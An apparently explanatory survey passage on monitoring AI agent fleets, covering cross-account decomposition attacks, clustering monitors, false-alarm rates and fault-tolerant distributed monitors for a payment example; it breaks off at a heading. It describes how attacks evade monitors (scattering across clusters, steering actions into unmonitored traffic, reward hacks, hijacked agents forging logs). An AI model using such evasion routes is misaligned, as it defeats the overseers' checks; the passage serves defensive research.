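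Tavakkoli and colleagues studied a different kind of aggregate harm, in which many identities together map out a service while each makes only a few ordinary requests. Their benchmark ran 10 to 10,000 scripted identities against a synthetic city service, and the detectors had access only to traffic at the service's edge. They trained the detectors on two of the seven attack policies. One detector, which compared how well models of known attacks and of harmless traffic fit the data, caught 100% of attacks that used those two policies and 3% of the others. It raised no false alarms, so it would have had a perfect score in a test that used only known attacks.

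Detectors that accumulated evidence over time did better on unfamiliar attacks. The standard method, CUSUM, adds new evidence to a running score, never lets the score drop below zero, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. It caught 75% of known and 20.5% of unfamiliar attacks, with false alarms on 1.25% of harmless runs. A version that combined several kinds of evidence caught no attacks in populations of 10 or 100 agents, 31.4% at 1,000, and 85.7% at 10,000. At the largest size, it caught 60 of 70 attack runs. Only 20 of the 70 used known policies, so it must have caught at least 40 of the 50 unfamiliar ones.

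That last result is encouraging and fits the arithmetic of pooled evidence. But the smallest attacking group was a fifth of the population, a much larger share than fifty agents among 10,000. The detector raised no false alarms at that size, but with only 40 harmless runs, the true rate could still be about 7%. The laboratory trials also had marked starts and ends, which a live service can't provide.

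### Linking activity across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a clustering monitor for an AI provider whose attackers spread one harmful task over many accounts. A standard monitor, which judges one conversation at a time, caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds. The new monitor works in four steps:

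1. A standard monitor gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model converts the conversation into a list of numbers, so that conversations with similar content get similar numbers.
3. The system adds the conversation to the nearest existing cluster, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
4. If the request looks suspicious, or its cluster has accumulated enough suspicious entries, a language model reads the evidence from several accounts and decides whether to allow the request.

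Comparing a request with cluster centres is much cheaper than comparing it with every past conversation, and few requests reach the fourth step. As a result, about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay. Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated traffic with different amounts of harmless background:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
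|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |

It also caught attacks about 30% earlier. These gains are modest, and they shrink as the background of harmless conversations grows. On a live service, harmful conversations would probably be much rarer than one in a hundred.

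Six testers with full access to the monitor's scores and clusters then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that a disguised attack could scatter across neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous examples stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to search several related clusters at once and remove duplicate evidence. To their surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), because attackers reused variants of them across accounts. Brown and colleagues say that an attacker who puts enough effort into disguise can still complete part of a task.

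Clustering depends on the parts of an attack having something in common that harmless requests lack. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers attacks whose parts have no such feature. For example, three accounts that each ask for something harmless might belong to three strangers, or to one person who combines the answers into something dangerous. The requests, accounts and timing are the same in both cases, so Ferrando's condition for a sufficient observation fails, and any monitor must either let the attacker through or refuse the strangers.

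The share of harmless requests a defender must refuse depends on how ordinary users appear. Sun and colleagues calculated it for an ideal defender that knows exactly what each request provides. If ordinary users keep returning in recognisable groups, the defender can stop every attack that gets only one attempt by refusing about 0.8% of comparable harmless requests. If every ordinary user also looks like a newcomer, it has to refuse 17.5%. Retries undo most of the benefit of recognisable groups, with attacks succeeding 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

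Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies, including an adaptation of Brown and colleagues' design. None stopped the attacks while refusing at most 1% of comparable requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. *TwinGate* (2026), an earlier system from some of the same researchers, works without account data and clearly beat other defences in its own evaluation. In the new tests, the TwinGate settings that refused at most 1% of comparable requests refused between 43% and 63% of unrelated ones.

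This result seems to contradict Brown and colleagues' because the two studies made different assumptions. Sun and colleagues decided at random which of several equivalent requests belonged to the attacker, so by design a monitor had nothing to find. The attacks in Brown and colleagues' study had similarities that clustering could detect. Sun and colleagues' experiments confirm that the limit is real but don't estimate how often actual attackers reach it.

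A defender that reaches this limit needs evidence beyond the requests themselves, or a way to make new identities harder or more expensive to obtain. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable identity checks, payment, reputation and narrower permissions. The payment company is fairly well placed because it knows its forty agents, and only the suppliers can hide who they are. It can verify each supplier's owner and bank account before the first payment, then apply the daily limit per owner. It can also start new suppliers on a lower limit. At 500 euros a day each, the twenty shell companies could collect 10,000 euros between them instead of 180,000.

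### False alarms in a million checks

A monitor can be accurate and still produce alarms that are almost all false. Suppose a fleet takes a million actions a day, of which ten are bad. A monitor checks every action, catches 90% of the bad ones and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest:

- True alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall more than a hundredfold, to about nine in a million. Accuracy is also a poor measure at fleet scale, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 99.999% of the time.

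*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, in tests, Anthropic's monitoring of training runs reliably detected around 90% of known reward hacks, in which a model scores well without properly doing the task. New or deliberately hidden misbehaviour could be harder to catch, so the 90% assumed here is not pessimistic. A monitor may also miss some actions because it never sees them. The same work cites an OpenAI figure of less than 0.1% for traffic outside its monitoring. But 0.1% of a million actions is 1,000, a hundred times the number of bad actions in this example. If an agent can steer its actions into that gap, high average coverage offers little protection.

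One answer is to run a check that uses little computation on everything and a more computationally intensive check on whatever the first one flags. Suppose the second check clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the true ones. About ten false alarms and eight true ones remain, which a person could review in a morning. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if the same model does both. The design also saves computation, and Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used it to cut the overhead of its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1%.

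Sorting alarms by severity can also reduce human reviewers' work. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an early-stage system for auditing documents in which fixed rules sent 10,210 minor findings to automated tracking and only 243 to people. Comparing whole runs with one another was more useful than comparing documents within a run, since 24% of the cross-run findings were serious and the within-run findings were all minor.

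However, the researchers had planted errors in some of the documents, and the monitors could not distinguish these from clean ones because defects in how the system's parts fitted together masked the signal. The rules shortened the queue but could not add errors that the monitors had missed. Thresholds also need to change with scale. Most of the monitors flagged anything more than two standard deviations from the mean in the worrying direction, or about 2.3% of normally distributed data. That is manageable for a batch of ten documents, but the same threshold would flag about 23,000 of a million actions.

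The company can also run fewer checks by testing each supplier's daily total. With 200 suppliers, that means 200 statistical checks a day instead of a million. At the same 0.1% false-alarm rate, they would produce one false alarm every five days on average. Checking a total against the daily limit is simple arithmetic, so it produces no false alarms if the records are right.

### What does pooling the data cost?

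Monitoring more widely requires someone to collect and keep the data. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching past conversations for requests that share a hidden goal. It acknowledges that the service would have to retain and search sensitive histories, which raises questions about consent, access and how long to keep them. An attacker who used several providers or anonymous sessions would still leave gaps in the record. The paper therefore presents the method as a way to prioritise cases for review, not as a complete defence.

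Storage costs depend heavily on what the monitor needs. A supplier code, an amount and a time might take 100 bytes, so a million payments a day would fill 100 megabytes. If the company kept a 100-kilobyte transcript of each one, it would need 100 gigabytes a day. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend recording meaningful events instead of every step, and monitoring high-stakes agents more closely. They also want log formats to specify from the start what gets recorded, who can read it and how long it is kept. They mention that network operators save money by recording only a sample of traffic, such as one packet in a thousand. A sample may be enough to spot trends, but the company can't enforce a daily limit if it records only some of its payments.

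Privacy measures can also undo the benefit of pooling data. If two firms replace supplier names with their own private codes, nobody can tell that both are paying the same supplier. They need a shared coding scheme, but that lets anyone who can generate the codes check whether a particular supplier appears in either firm's data.

Who can demand monitoring data depends on who governs the agents. A single company can require logs from its whole fleet. When several organisations deploy agents on a shared platform, Reid and colleagues suggest the platform's rules should require members to share monitoring data so the operator can look for patterns across all the agents. On the open internet, no central authority can impose such a rule.

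Sometimes a company can avoid pooling by dividing the limit. Suppose the fleet pays through four banks that don't share records. If each bank caps payments to a supplier at 2,500 euros a day, the total can't exceed 10,000 euros, and no bank needs to know what the others have paid. But then no bank can pay a 3,000-euro invoice in a single payment, even on a day with no other payments. Dividing the limit among forty agents would leave each with 250 euros, too little for a 300-euro payment. The banks could exchange running totals to avoid this, but then a payment might have to wait for a bank that has stopped responding.

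## How do monitors with partial views reach one verdict when some may stop?

When four banks share one supplier limit, or one server records approvals and another records payments, no monitor receives the whole trace. The company could send every event to a central monitor, but it would get no verdicts while that monitor was down. Instead, the monitors could exchange messages and work out the verdict together. How well this works depends on what the company can assume about clocks, message delays and crashes.

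### When every monitor works and every message arrives

Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL monitoring*, describe a method for systems such as cars, whose internal networks have little room for a constant stream of sensor readings. Each monitor starts with a copy of the whole formula. After each step, it rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. This rewriting is called progression, and two of its rules are:

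- G p becomes "p held at this step, and G p holds from the next step on".
- p U q becomes "q held at this step, or p held at this step and p U q holds from the next step on".

The monitor then replaces each statement about the current step with true or false. If the whole formula reduces to true or false, that value is the verdict.

A monitor with a partial view can't always fill in these values. If the payment monitor assumed that any approval it didn't see never happened, it would raise an alarm at every payment. In Bauer and Falcone's method, it turns the unknown fact into a question about the past, such as "was there an approval one step ago?", and sends the remaining formula to a monitor that can answer. Each monitor keeps a short record of its own events so that it can answer such questions.

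Let R stand for the approval rule, (¬pay U approve) ∨ G ¬pay, and let Y mean "one step ago". Suppose an agent pays invoice 17 at step 1 and a manager approves it only at step 2. One monitor receives approvals and the other receives payments:

| Step | Event | Approval monitor's formula after the step | Payment monitor's formula after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | ¬Y pay ∧ R | Y approve ∨ R |
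| 1 | pay | ¬Y pay ∧ R | Y approve |
| 2 | approve | false | false |

At step 0, the approval monitor finds no approval, so the rule is unbroken only if there was no payment either. The payment monitor finds no payment, so either an approval has already satisfied the rule or the rule still applies. Each monitor sends its formula to the other.

At step 1, each monitor looks up the answer about step 0, which reduces both formulas to R, and then rewrites R using the new event. The payment monitor has recorded a payment, so the rule can hold only if there was an approval at the same step. It sends "Y approve" to the approval monitor, which finds no approval at step 1 and reports a violation at step 2. The payment monitor reaches the same verdict from the formula it received.

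The violation happened at step 1, but the monitors reported it at step 2. Bauer and Falcone prove that with n monitors this delay is at most n steps, so each monitor needs to store only its last n events. With 40 monitors and one-second steps, a verdict could arrive 40 seconds late, which is fine for an audit but slow for a gateway.

The company can shorten the steps only so far, because a message sent at one step has to arrive by the next. But if the steps are long, an approval and a payment can fall in the same step, and the formula accepts them even if the payment came first.

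In simulations with three monitors, the method used 24% to 28% as many messages as a central monitor on random formulas, and about 8% as many on two common kinds of rule. The savings would be smaller for a payment company, because the simulated central version had every monitor send a message at every step, even when it had nothing to report. A company could send only actual approvals and payments. The method can also send messages when nothing has happened, as the two monitors did at step 0 in the example above.

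### When the clocks disagree

Bauer and Falcone assume all the monitors' steps line up, but the clocks on real servers drift apart. Suppose the approval server logs an approval at 10:42:00.3 and the payment server logs the payment at 10:42:00.5. If the two clocks can differ by a second, the payment may have come first.

Without information about the clocks or about messages between the servers, a monitor has to consider every way of merging the two logs. Two logs of ten events each can be merged in 184,756 orders. Ganguly and Bonakdarpour (2023), in *Stream-based Decentralized Runtime Verification*, reduce this number by assuming that any two clocks differ by less than a known bound, ε, a setting they call partially synchronous. If two events have timestamps more than ε apart, their order is certain. In the example, the approval must have come first if the bound is 0.1 seconds, but either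 order is possible if it is one second.

The method uses a specification language that supports arithmetic, so the method can also handle running totals. When the timing of an input is uncertain, the monitor calculates every possible output value. In one example, one input could be 3 or 5 at a given moment and the other could be 1 or 3, so their sum could be 4, 6 or 8.

The daily limit has the same problem at midnight. Suppose a supplier has received 9,800 euros on Monday, and the log shows another 300 euros 0.2 seconds after midnight. If the clock could be a second fast, Monday's total is either 9,800 or 10,100 euros, and the monitor can't determine whether the fleet broke the limit. To be safe, a gateway could count such a payment towards both days. This would use up some of Tuesday's allowance but keep both days under the limit.

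The company can also remove the uncertainty about approvals. The gateway could hold each payment until its own clock is at least ε past the approval's timestamp. A better solution is to have the approval service issue an unpredictable code that the payment request must include. Nobody can include the code before it is issued, so the approval must have come first, whatever the clocks show.

Ganguly and Bonakdarpour still assume that every monitor keeps working and that every message arrives unaltered within a known time, so all the monitors hold the same partly solved equations at the end of each round. If one monitor crashed, the others would be left waiting for a message that never came.

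### Is a silent monitor slow or dead?

When delays have no guaranteed limit, a monitor can't distinguish a crashed monitor from a slow one, so no timeout is reliably long enough. If the payment monitor stops waiting for a reply about invoice 17 after ten seconds, the reply might arrive after eleven. Without a timeout, the payment monitor would wait forever for a reply from a crashed monitor.

A failure detector is a component that supplies each monitor with a list of others it suspects have crashed. The list may be wrong. Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, describe such detectors by two properties:

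- Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every monitor that has crashed.
- Accuracy limits how often, or for how long, it suspects monitors that are still working.

A detector can easily achieve completeness alone by always suspecting every monitor, or accuracy alone by never suspecting any. With no limit on delays, no detector can guarantee both full completeness and no false suspicions.

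Each monitor can send a "still running" message every second, and the others can suspect it has stopped after five seconds of silence. If a message from a suspected monitor then arrives, they stop suspecting it and double the time they wait. If message delays eventually stay below some limit, even an unknown one, the false suspicions will eventually stop because each one lengthens the wait.

The monitors need this help to agree on a single verdict. In the consensus problem, each monitor proposes a verdict, and all those that keep working must eventually settle on the same one of the proposed verdicts. *Consensus using Asynchronous Failure Detectors* (Lynch and Sastry, 2015) starts from the classical result that, without timing guarantees, no deterministic protocol can ensure consensus if even one monitor may crash.

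The proof concerns the step that rules out one of the two possible verdicts, "satisfied" or "violated". Suppose one monitor takes this step and then stops responding before any other monitor receives a message about it. The others must be able to finish without that monitor, since it may have crashed. But they can't tell whether it took the step, so they risk settling on the verdict it ruled out. A protocol can avoid this risk by waiting for the monitor to respond, but then it may never finish.

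A failure detector can get around this result, even if it never stops making mistakes. Chandra and Toueg show that some detectors make consensus possible however many monitors crash, while others make it possible only if a majority keep working. Lynch and Sastry study a detector called Ω, which eventually names the same working monitor as leader to all working monitors. Before that, it may name different or crashed leaders for any finite time. Ω is a weakest detector that suffices, meaning that any detector strong enough for consensus can be used to build it.

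The impossibility result is probably not a serious obstacle for a company with a few monitors on a well-run network. Delays are usually short, so a protocol with a leader and timeouts will usually finish. When it doesn't, a fail-closed gateway holds the payments until the monitors agree.

### How many different verdicts do the monitors need?

If the monitors can't wait for agreement, each can report its own verdict and leave someone else to interpret the combined reports. Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers prove in *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring* that no scheme with only two possible reports works for every property. For example, if any report of "false" raises an alarm, a monitor that has received a request but not its acknowledgement would raise one even if another monitor had the acknowledgement.

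*Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification* (Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues, 2022) extended this work to temporal logic. In its model, each monitor gets a partial but truthful sample of the system's current state. It writes the sample to a shared memory, reads what the others have written, and may repeat this a fixed number of times. It then reports a verdict without waiting for the others. The goal is to recover the four-valued verdict that a single monitor with all the samples would give.

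Their example has two requests, r1 and r2, and two acknowledgements, a1 and a2. Each request needs an acknowledgement, and no acknowledgement may come before its request. For the payment company, r1 could be an instruction to the bank and a1 the bank's confirmation. Monitors A and B treat anything they have no information about as not having happened. The following two cases cause trouble:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
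|---|---|---|
| What happened | r1, a1 | r1, a1, r2 |
| Correct verdict | satisfied so far | violated so far |
| Events A has received | r1 | r1, a1, r2 |
| A's verdict | violated so far | violated so far |
| Events B has received | r1, a1 | r1, a1 |
| B's verdict | satisfied so far | satisfied so far |

In case 1, A finishes before B has written anything, so B ends up with more information. In case 2, B finishes first, so A ends up with more. A and B report the same verdicts in both cases, but the correct answers differ, so any rule for combining the verdicts must be wrong in one case. The reader can't tell which monitor had more information, so the rule fails even though no monitor crashed and together they had all the facts.

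With one request and one acknowledgement, four verdicts are enough. Once a monitor has both events, its "satisfied" verdict can override all others, and otherwise "violated so far" can override "satisfied so far". With two request-acknowledgement pairs, neither "so far" verdict can always take priority, because the correct verdict keeps changing as monitors receive more information.

The alternation number k measures how often this can happen. Start with no facts about the current state, treat unknown facts as false, and add facts in any order. Each time the formula's value changes between true and false, count one change. The alternation number is the largest count that any trace and any order of facts can produce. For the two pairs, it is 4:

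1. With no facts, the formula is true.
2. Adding r1 makes it false.
3. Adding a1 makes it true.
4. Adding r2 makes it false.
5. Adding a2 makes it true.

A long formula can still have a small alternation number. If a rule requires ten facts to be true at once, k is 1, because the value changes only when the tenth fact arrives.

Bonakdarpour and colleagues prove that, for every even k, some formulas with alternation number k need at least k+1 different verdicts when there are more than k monitors. This holds however many times the monitors exchange information. They prove it with a variant of the example in which at least one request, but not all of them, must have an acknowledgement. The table above covers the original formula when the monitors exchange information once.

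They also prove that 2⌈k/2⌉+4 verdicts are always enough, where ⌈k/2⌉ means k/2 rounded up. Each "so far" verdict gets a number indicating how much information it is based on. The simplest choice is the number of times the value could have changed, given the monitor's facts. In case 1, A reports "violated so far, 1" and B reports "satisfied so far, 2". In case 2, B reports the same, but A reports "violated so far, 3". The reader takes the verdict with the highest number, which is correct in both cases.

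This works because the shared memory only accumulates facts. A monitor that reads it later gets everything an earlier reader got, so the best-informed monitor always has the highest number. Counting every change would take 2k+4 verdicts. Bonakdarpour and colleagues need about k fewer because they let neighbouring counts share a level and fix which verdict takes precedence within it. That leaves ⌈k/2⌉+1 levels with two verdicts each, plus the final "satisfied" and "violated".

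For k = 4, the formula gives eight verdicts. *Challenges in Fault-tolerant Distributed Runtime Verification*, an earlier overview by the same researchers (Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues), uses six verdicts for the two pairs.

The payment company can often avoid the problem. It could ask for a separate verdict on each invoice, since a single pair needs only four verdicts. The monitors could also report the events they received along with their verdicts, so the reader can combine the events and check the rule directly. The theorem limits how little the monitors can report, so it matters most when bandwidth or privacy rules out sending the events.

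The guarantee also doesn't apply to a state during which a monitor crashes, because that monitor may have held the only record of an event. If up to t monitors may crash, at least t+1 need to receive each event. The model also assumes that the system stays in one state until all the working monitors have reported. A gateway can do this for payments by holding each one until the monitors finish, but most agent actions don't pass through a gateway.

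### What if the fleet keeps moving?

Castañeda and Rodríguez (2025), in *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems*, drop the assumption that the system waits. They prove that monitors can then decide a property only if it does not depend on the order of events at different processes. If a trace satisfies such a property, so must any trace made by reordering events in a finite initial part while keeping each process's own events in order. The result holds even with infinitely many possible verdicts, any way of interpreting them and much more powerful shared-memory operations.

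The approval rule fails this test if approvals and payments happen on different servers. Suppose the monitors on the two servers exchange messages, then the approval happens, then the payment, and then the monitors exchange messages again. If the payment came first, each monitor would still record the same local event between the same messages. The monitors must therefore give the same verdicts in both cases, even though the payment followed its approval in only one of them. Extra verdicts can't help because the monitors have no evidence of the order.

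Apart from the midnight problem, the daily limit passes this test, because a supplier's total is the same whatever order the payments came in. This result therefore doesn't rule out monitoring it. But passing the test doesn't guarantee that a rule can be monitored. Castañeda and Rodríguez describe a shared counter whose readings may lag behind but must eventually catch up. The order of events on different servers doesn't matter, yet no monitor can be sure that an outdated reading won't be corrected later. Monitors can handle this counter only under a weaker standard, which allows a finite number of false alarms on a correct run and requires infinitely many alarms on an incorrect one.

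They also describe how to get around the impossibility by making the system record more about the order of its operations. Each process announces an operation in shared memory before starting it. When the operation finishes, the process attaches a list of all the operations announced so far. If one operation finished before another began, the lists show this. If the two overlapped, the monitors may reconstruct them as having happened one after the other.

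With these lists, monitors can check much stronger ordering requirements, but they may raise an alarm on a correct run. After such a false alarm, they can produce an incorrect run that the same system could have generated and that would have looked identical to them. The alarm is still useful because it exposes a real fault in the system. The approval code described earlier works similarly for payments, since it puts the evidence of order into the payment request itself.

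### Sharing only what is worth the cost

In the methods described so far, monitors share whatever information the method requires. *Runtime Verification with Rational Multi-Monitors* (Catta, Ferrando and Malvone, 2025) instead proposes monitors that compare the value of information with the resources needed to send it. Each monitor has its own rules to check, its own partial view and limited resources for communication.

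In one example, a smart home's kitchen monitor has to check that the gas valve is never open while the residents are asleep, but only the presence monitor can detect whether they are asleep. The presence monitor, in turn, needs the coffee machine's status from the kitchen monitor, so the two can exchange this information.

A central program called the orchestrator collects the requests and checks whether the monitors can get what they need within their budgets. If they can, it tells them what to exchange during the next batch of events. If not, the monitors can ask for a different set of facts. After each batch, monitors that have reached a final verdict drop out, and the rest negotiate again.

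Catta and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 random formulas. Monitors that traded information reached a defined verdict on 9,020 of them, compared with 5,760 for standard monitors. In a few example traces, standard monitors also gave wrong verdicts because they treated missing information as false. One monitor that had no data about a coffee machine reported that the machine had failed to start.

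The standard monitors in this comparison shared nothing, so the gain mostly shows that sharing helps. It doesn't show how much communication the trading monitors avoided by sharing selectively, or how many more formulas they would have settled by sharing everything. A definite verdict from the trading monitors is always correct, but they may not reach one.

The method is also a poor fit for monitors that crash. As written, it has the orchestrator wait for a message from every active monitor in each round, so one crashed monitor could stall the rest. If the orchestrator crashed, trading would stop.

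The four banks from the previous section could share selectively without an orchestrator. Each starts with an allowance of 2,500 euros per supplier per day. If one bank needs to pay a 3,000-euro invoice, it asks another for 500 euros of unused allowance. The second bank first lowers its own limit to 2,000 euros, then sends a message letting the first raise its limit to 3,000. If the message gets lost or the second bank crashes, 500 euros of allowance go unused that day, but the total still can't exceed 10,000 euros. The first bank only has to avoid counting the same transfer twice. The banks don't need to agree on a running total, though a crash can delay a large payment.

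This arrangement depends on the second bank lowering its limit, and the other methods similarly depend on monitors reporting truthfully. In Bauer and Falcone's method, an approval monitor could report an approval that never happened. In the numbered scheme, a single monitor could attach the highest number to a false verdict and override all the others. Bonakdarpour and colleagues leave the problem of monitors that send false reports open.

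## How many monitors must see each event when some may lie?

A monitor that receives a report of a payment it did not see must decide whether to accept the report. If it accepts every such report, one lying monitor can invent payments, but if it accepts none, it misses every payment that only other monitors saw. Rodríguez and colleagues ask how many monitors must see each event for the honest ones to avoid both errors.

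In this model, an execution is a finished set of events, I, with any information about order or time stored in the events themselves. Each monitor starts with a sample, the part of I that it observed. The execution has overlap x if at least x monitors observed each event. The task, called x-reconstruction, is for every honest monitor to recover exactly I, without missing real events or adding false ones.

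If up to t monitors may crash, reconstruction is possible exactly when at least t+1 monitors see each event. If up to t monitors may be Byzantine, meaning they can behave arbitrarily and even lie, at least 2t+1 must see each event.

### Monitors that can only crash

In the crash protocol, each monitor sends its sample to all the others. It waits until it has samples from n−t monitors, counting its own, and then combines them. It can't safely wait for more, because the other t may have crashed.

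At most t samples are missing when the monitor stops, so if t+1 monitors saw an event, at least one of their samples has arrived. Every event in the combined set is real because a monitor that can only crash never sends false data. If only t monitors saw the event, all of them might crash before sending anything, and the remaining monitors would have the same information as if the event had never happened.

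### Monitors that may lie

Lying monitors call for a stricter protocol:

1. Each monitor sends its sample to all the others.
2. It accepts only the first sample from each sender and counts how many samples contain each event. These are the event's supporters.
3. Once it has n−t samples, it checks every event reported so far. It keeps an event with at least t+1 supporters. It rules an event out if the supporters and the missing samples together number at most t, since the event can then never reach t+1.
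4. If any event falls into neither group, the monitor waits for another sample and checks again. Otherwise it stops, and outputs the events it kept along with everything in its own sample.

For example, take seven monitors, of which at most two lie. Monitors 1 to 5 witnessed a real payment, P. Monitors 1 and 2 are liars, and they leave P out of their samples and add G, a payment that never happened. Monitor 7 saw neither:

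| Samples monitor 7 has | Supporters of P | Supporters of G | Samples missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Wait, since either could reach 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Wait, since either could reach 3 |
| All seven | 3 | 2 | 0 | Keep P, rule out G |

After five samples, the false payment has more support than the real one. If monitors always stopped at n−t samples, each event would need 3t+1 witnesses. Of these, t could lie to hide the event and another t could be honest but slow, so t+1 more would be needed to support it. The waiting rule reduces the requirement to 2t+1.

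The wait always ends by the time every honest sample has arrived. At that point, each real event has at least t+1 supporters, because at most t of its 2t+1 witnesses lie. The monitors that support a false event and those whose samples are missing are all liars, so together they number at most t.

The monitor can't stop too early either. When it stops, at most t samples are missing, and each real event has at least t+1 honest witnesses, so at least one of them has already reported the event. The monitor can't rule the event out, because the samples that report it and the missing samples add up to more than t.

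A liar may send different samples to different monitors, but no honest monitor will ever count more than t supporters for a false event. The honest monitors therefore don't have to agree on what a liar said, so the protocol avoids the impossibility result for consensus and can work with fewer than the 3t+1 monitors that agreement requires.

### Why 2t witnesses are too few

Suppose one monitor may lie and only two monitors witness each payment. If a third monitor receives a report from only one witness, it cannot tell whether that witness invented the payment or the other witness is hiding a real one. It must treat both cases the same way, so it will get one of them wrong.

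The honest witness at least knows that the payment is real. But Rodríguez and colleagues construct a harder example in which no honest monitor can recover the whole execution. With t = 1, it needs five monitors. Monitor A reports a payment of 5,000 euros to supplier S, B reports one of 3,000, and C reports one of 6,000. D and E report only an unrelated payment, which they both saw. One of the three payments to S is false, and there are three possibilities:

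| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | B | A | C |
| False payment | 3,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Real payments | 5,000 and 6,000 | 3,000 and 6,000 | 5,000 and 3,000 |
| True total | 11,000 | 9,000 | 8,000 |

In each case, the liar witnessed both real payments but reports only the false one, so every real payment has two witnesses. D and E receive the same messages in all three cases. A can't distinguish case 1 from case 3, and C can't distinguish case 1 from case 2. So in case 1, no honest monitor can safely conclude that the fleet broke the 10,000-euro limit.

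All five monitors have already reported, so waiting longer won't help. Asking more questions won't help either, because the liar can keep answering as if it were an honest monitor that had seen only the false payment. For larger t, the proof replaces each monitor in the example with a group of t monitors.

### When can a client trust a verdict?

The company also needs a way to use the monitors' verdicts. Rodríguez and colleagues consider a client, such as an auditor or an alerting service, that takes no part in the protocol and trusts no single monitor. They prove that the client needs a certificate of t+1 matching verdicts, so that at least one comes from an honest monitor.

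That honest monitor could still be wrong about a globally dependent requirement, such as the daily limit, if it saw only part of the execution. A requirement is globally dependent if removing one or more events from any execution that satisfies it always leaves events that could also belong to an execution that violates it.

Rodríguez and colleagues prove this for several classic requirements. In leader election, for instance, a monitor that has seen one process declare itself leader can't rule out a second declaration elsewhere.

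For these requirements, an honest monitor must rebuild the whole execution before it reports "satisfied", but it can report "violated" as soon as it establishes that real payments exceed the limit. One proof in the paper's appendix also requires a complete view for "violated", but the paper's definition of safety makes this unnecessary.

The rule that approval must precede payment seems to fall outside this class, though Rodríguez and colleagues do not discuss such rules. If a monitor has a record of a payment but not of its approval, the approval may have reached other monitors. The rule counted as a safety requirement earlier because the monitor had the whole trace so far, whereas here it may be missing past events. A monitor should therefore rebuild the execution before it reports either verdict on the rule.

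### Seven monitors for the payment fleet

With n = 7 monitors, of which t = 2 may lie, at least five must see every payment. A monitor that did not see a payment needs three supporters to accept it, and an auditor needs three matching verdicts. The five honest monitors can always supply both the supporters and the verdicts, even if both liars stay silent.

With one witness fewer, the auditor can get a false all-clear. Suppose only monitors 1 to 4 witness a payment that breaks the daily limit, and monitors 1 and 2 hide it. Monitors 3 and 4 report a violation because they saw the payment themselves. Monitors 5, 6 and 7 count two supporters and no missing samples, so they rule the payment out and report "satisfied". The auditor then gets the same wrong verdict from three honest monitors. It can't rely on the two violation reports, because two liars could send the same reports on a day when the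 fleet kept to the limit.

The company therefore has to guarantee that five monitors see every payment, not just on average. The gateway could send each record to five of the seven monitors in rotation, so each receives about 71% of the payments. With 20 monitors, of which at most two can be faulty, each would receive only 25%.

*Distributed Download from an External Data Source in Asynchronous Faulty Settings* (Augustine, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same numbers for a different problem. A group has to copy data from a trusted source while querying it as little as possible. For each item, 2t+1 members query the source and send the value to the others, who accept it once t+1 members have reported the same value. Members can wait for these matching reports because they know in advance which items exist.

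Augustine and colleagues also describe randomized protocols in which a member resolves conflicting reports by querying the source at a point where they differ. Similarly, a payment company that trusts its bank's ledger could have an employee look up a payment when monitors disagree about it. Reconstruction is more useful when the company has no complete record or can't consult it often.

The protocol needs few messages, but they can be large. Each monitor sends its sample once to every other monitor, so the number of messages grows with the square of n, and seven monitors send 42. If the fleet makes a million payments a day and each record takes 100 bytes, an average sample is about 71 megabytes and the 42 messages total about 3 gigabytes. Rodríguez and colleagues leave open whether short cryptographic proofs could replace the full samples.

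### What if the assumptions fail?

The guarantee holds only if no more than t monitors lie. If three of the seven lie, they can make the others accept a payment that never happened and give the auditor three matching false verdicts. Raising t to 3 would require all seven monitors to see every payment. Even that would not help if the monitors were AI models that all misread the same invoice, and a single number t describes such shared failures poorly. For structured payment records, the company can avoid this particular risk by using ordinary programs as monitors.

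The protocol also assumes a single finished execution, but the fleet keeps making payments. The company could run the protocol at the close of each day, though by then any excess payments would have left the bank. The protocol is therefore better suited to auditing than to controlling a gateway. Shorter batches would give faster verdicts, but each monitor would have to confirm that it had all its records for a batch before sending its sample. If a record arrived too late, the payment would have one fewer witness.

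Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that monitors could identify a member that sends contradictory samples and exclude it from later runs, which would reduce the overlap the monitors need.

Messages between honest monitors must eventually arrive, and nobody may send a message in another monitor's name. The paper does not separate these two conditions, but breaking them has different effects. If messages get lost, a monitor may wait forever, but it won't output a wrong set, because it never rules out an event that the missing samples could still confirm. Impersonation is more dangerous because a liar that can send samples in the names of three monitors can make the others accept any payment it invents.

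Although lying monitors can't alter the watched system in this model, the system may give the monitors false information. If a hijacked agent writes its own payment log, five honest monitors may all receive the same false record and confirm it. The records should therefore come from the gateway or the bank, ideally in a log that reveals tampering.

### Would signed records need fewer witnesses?

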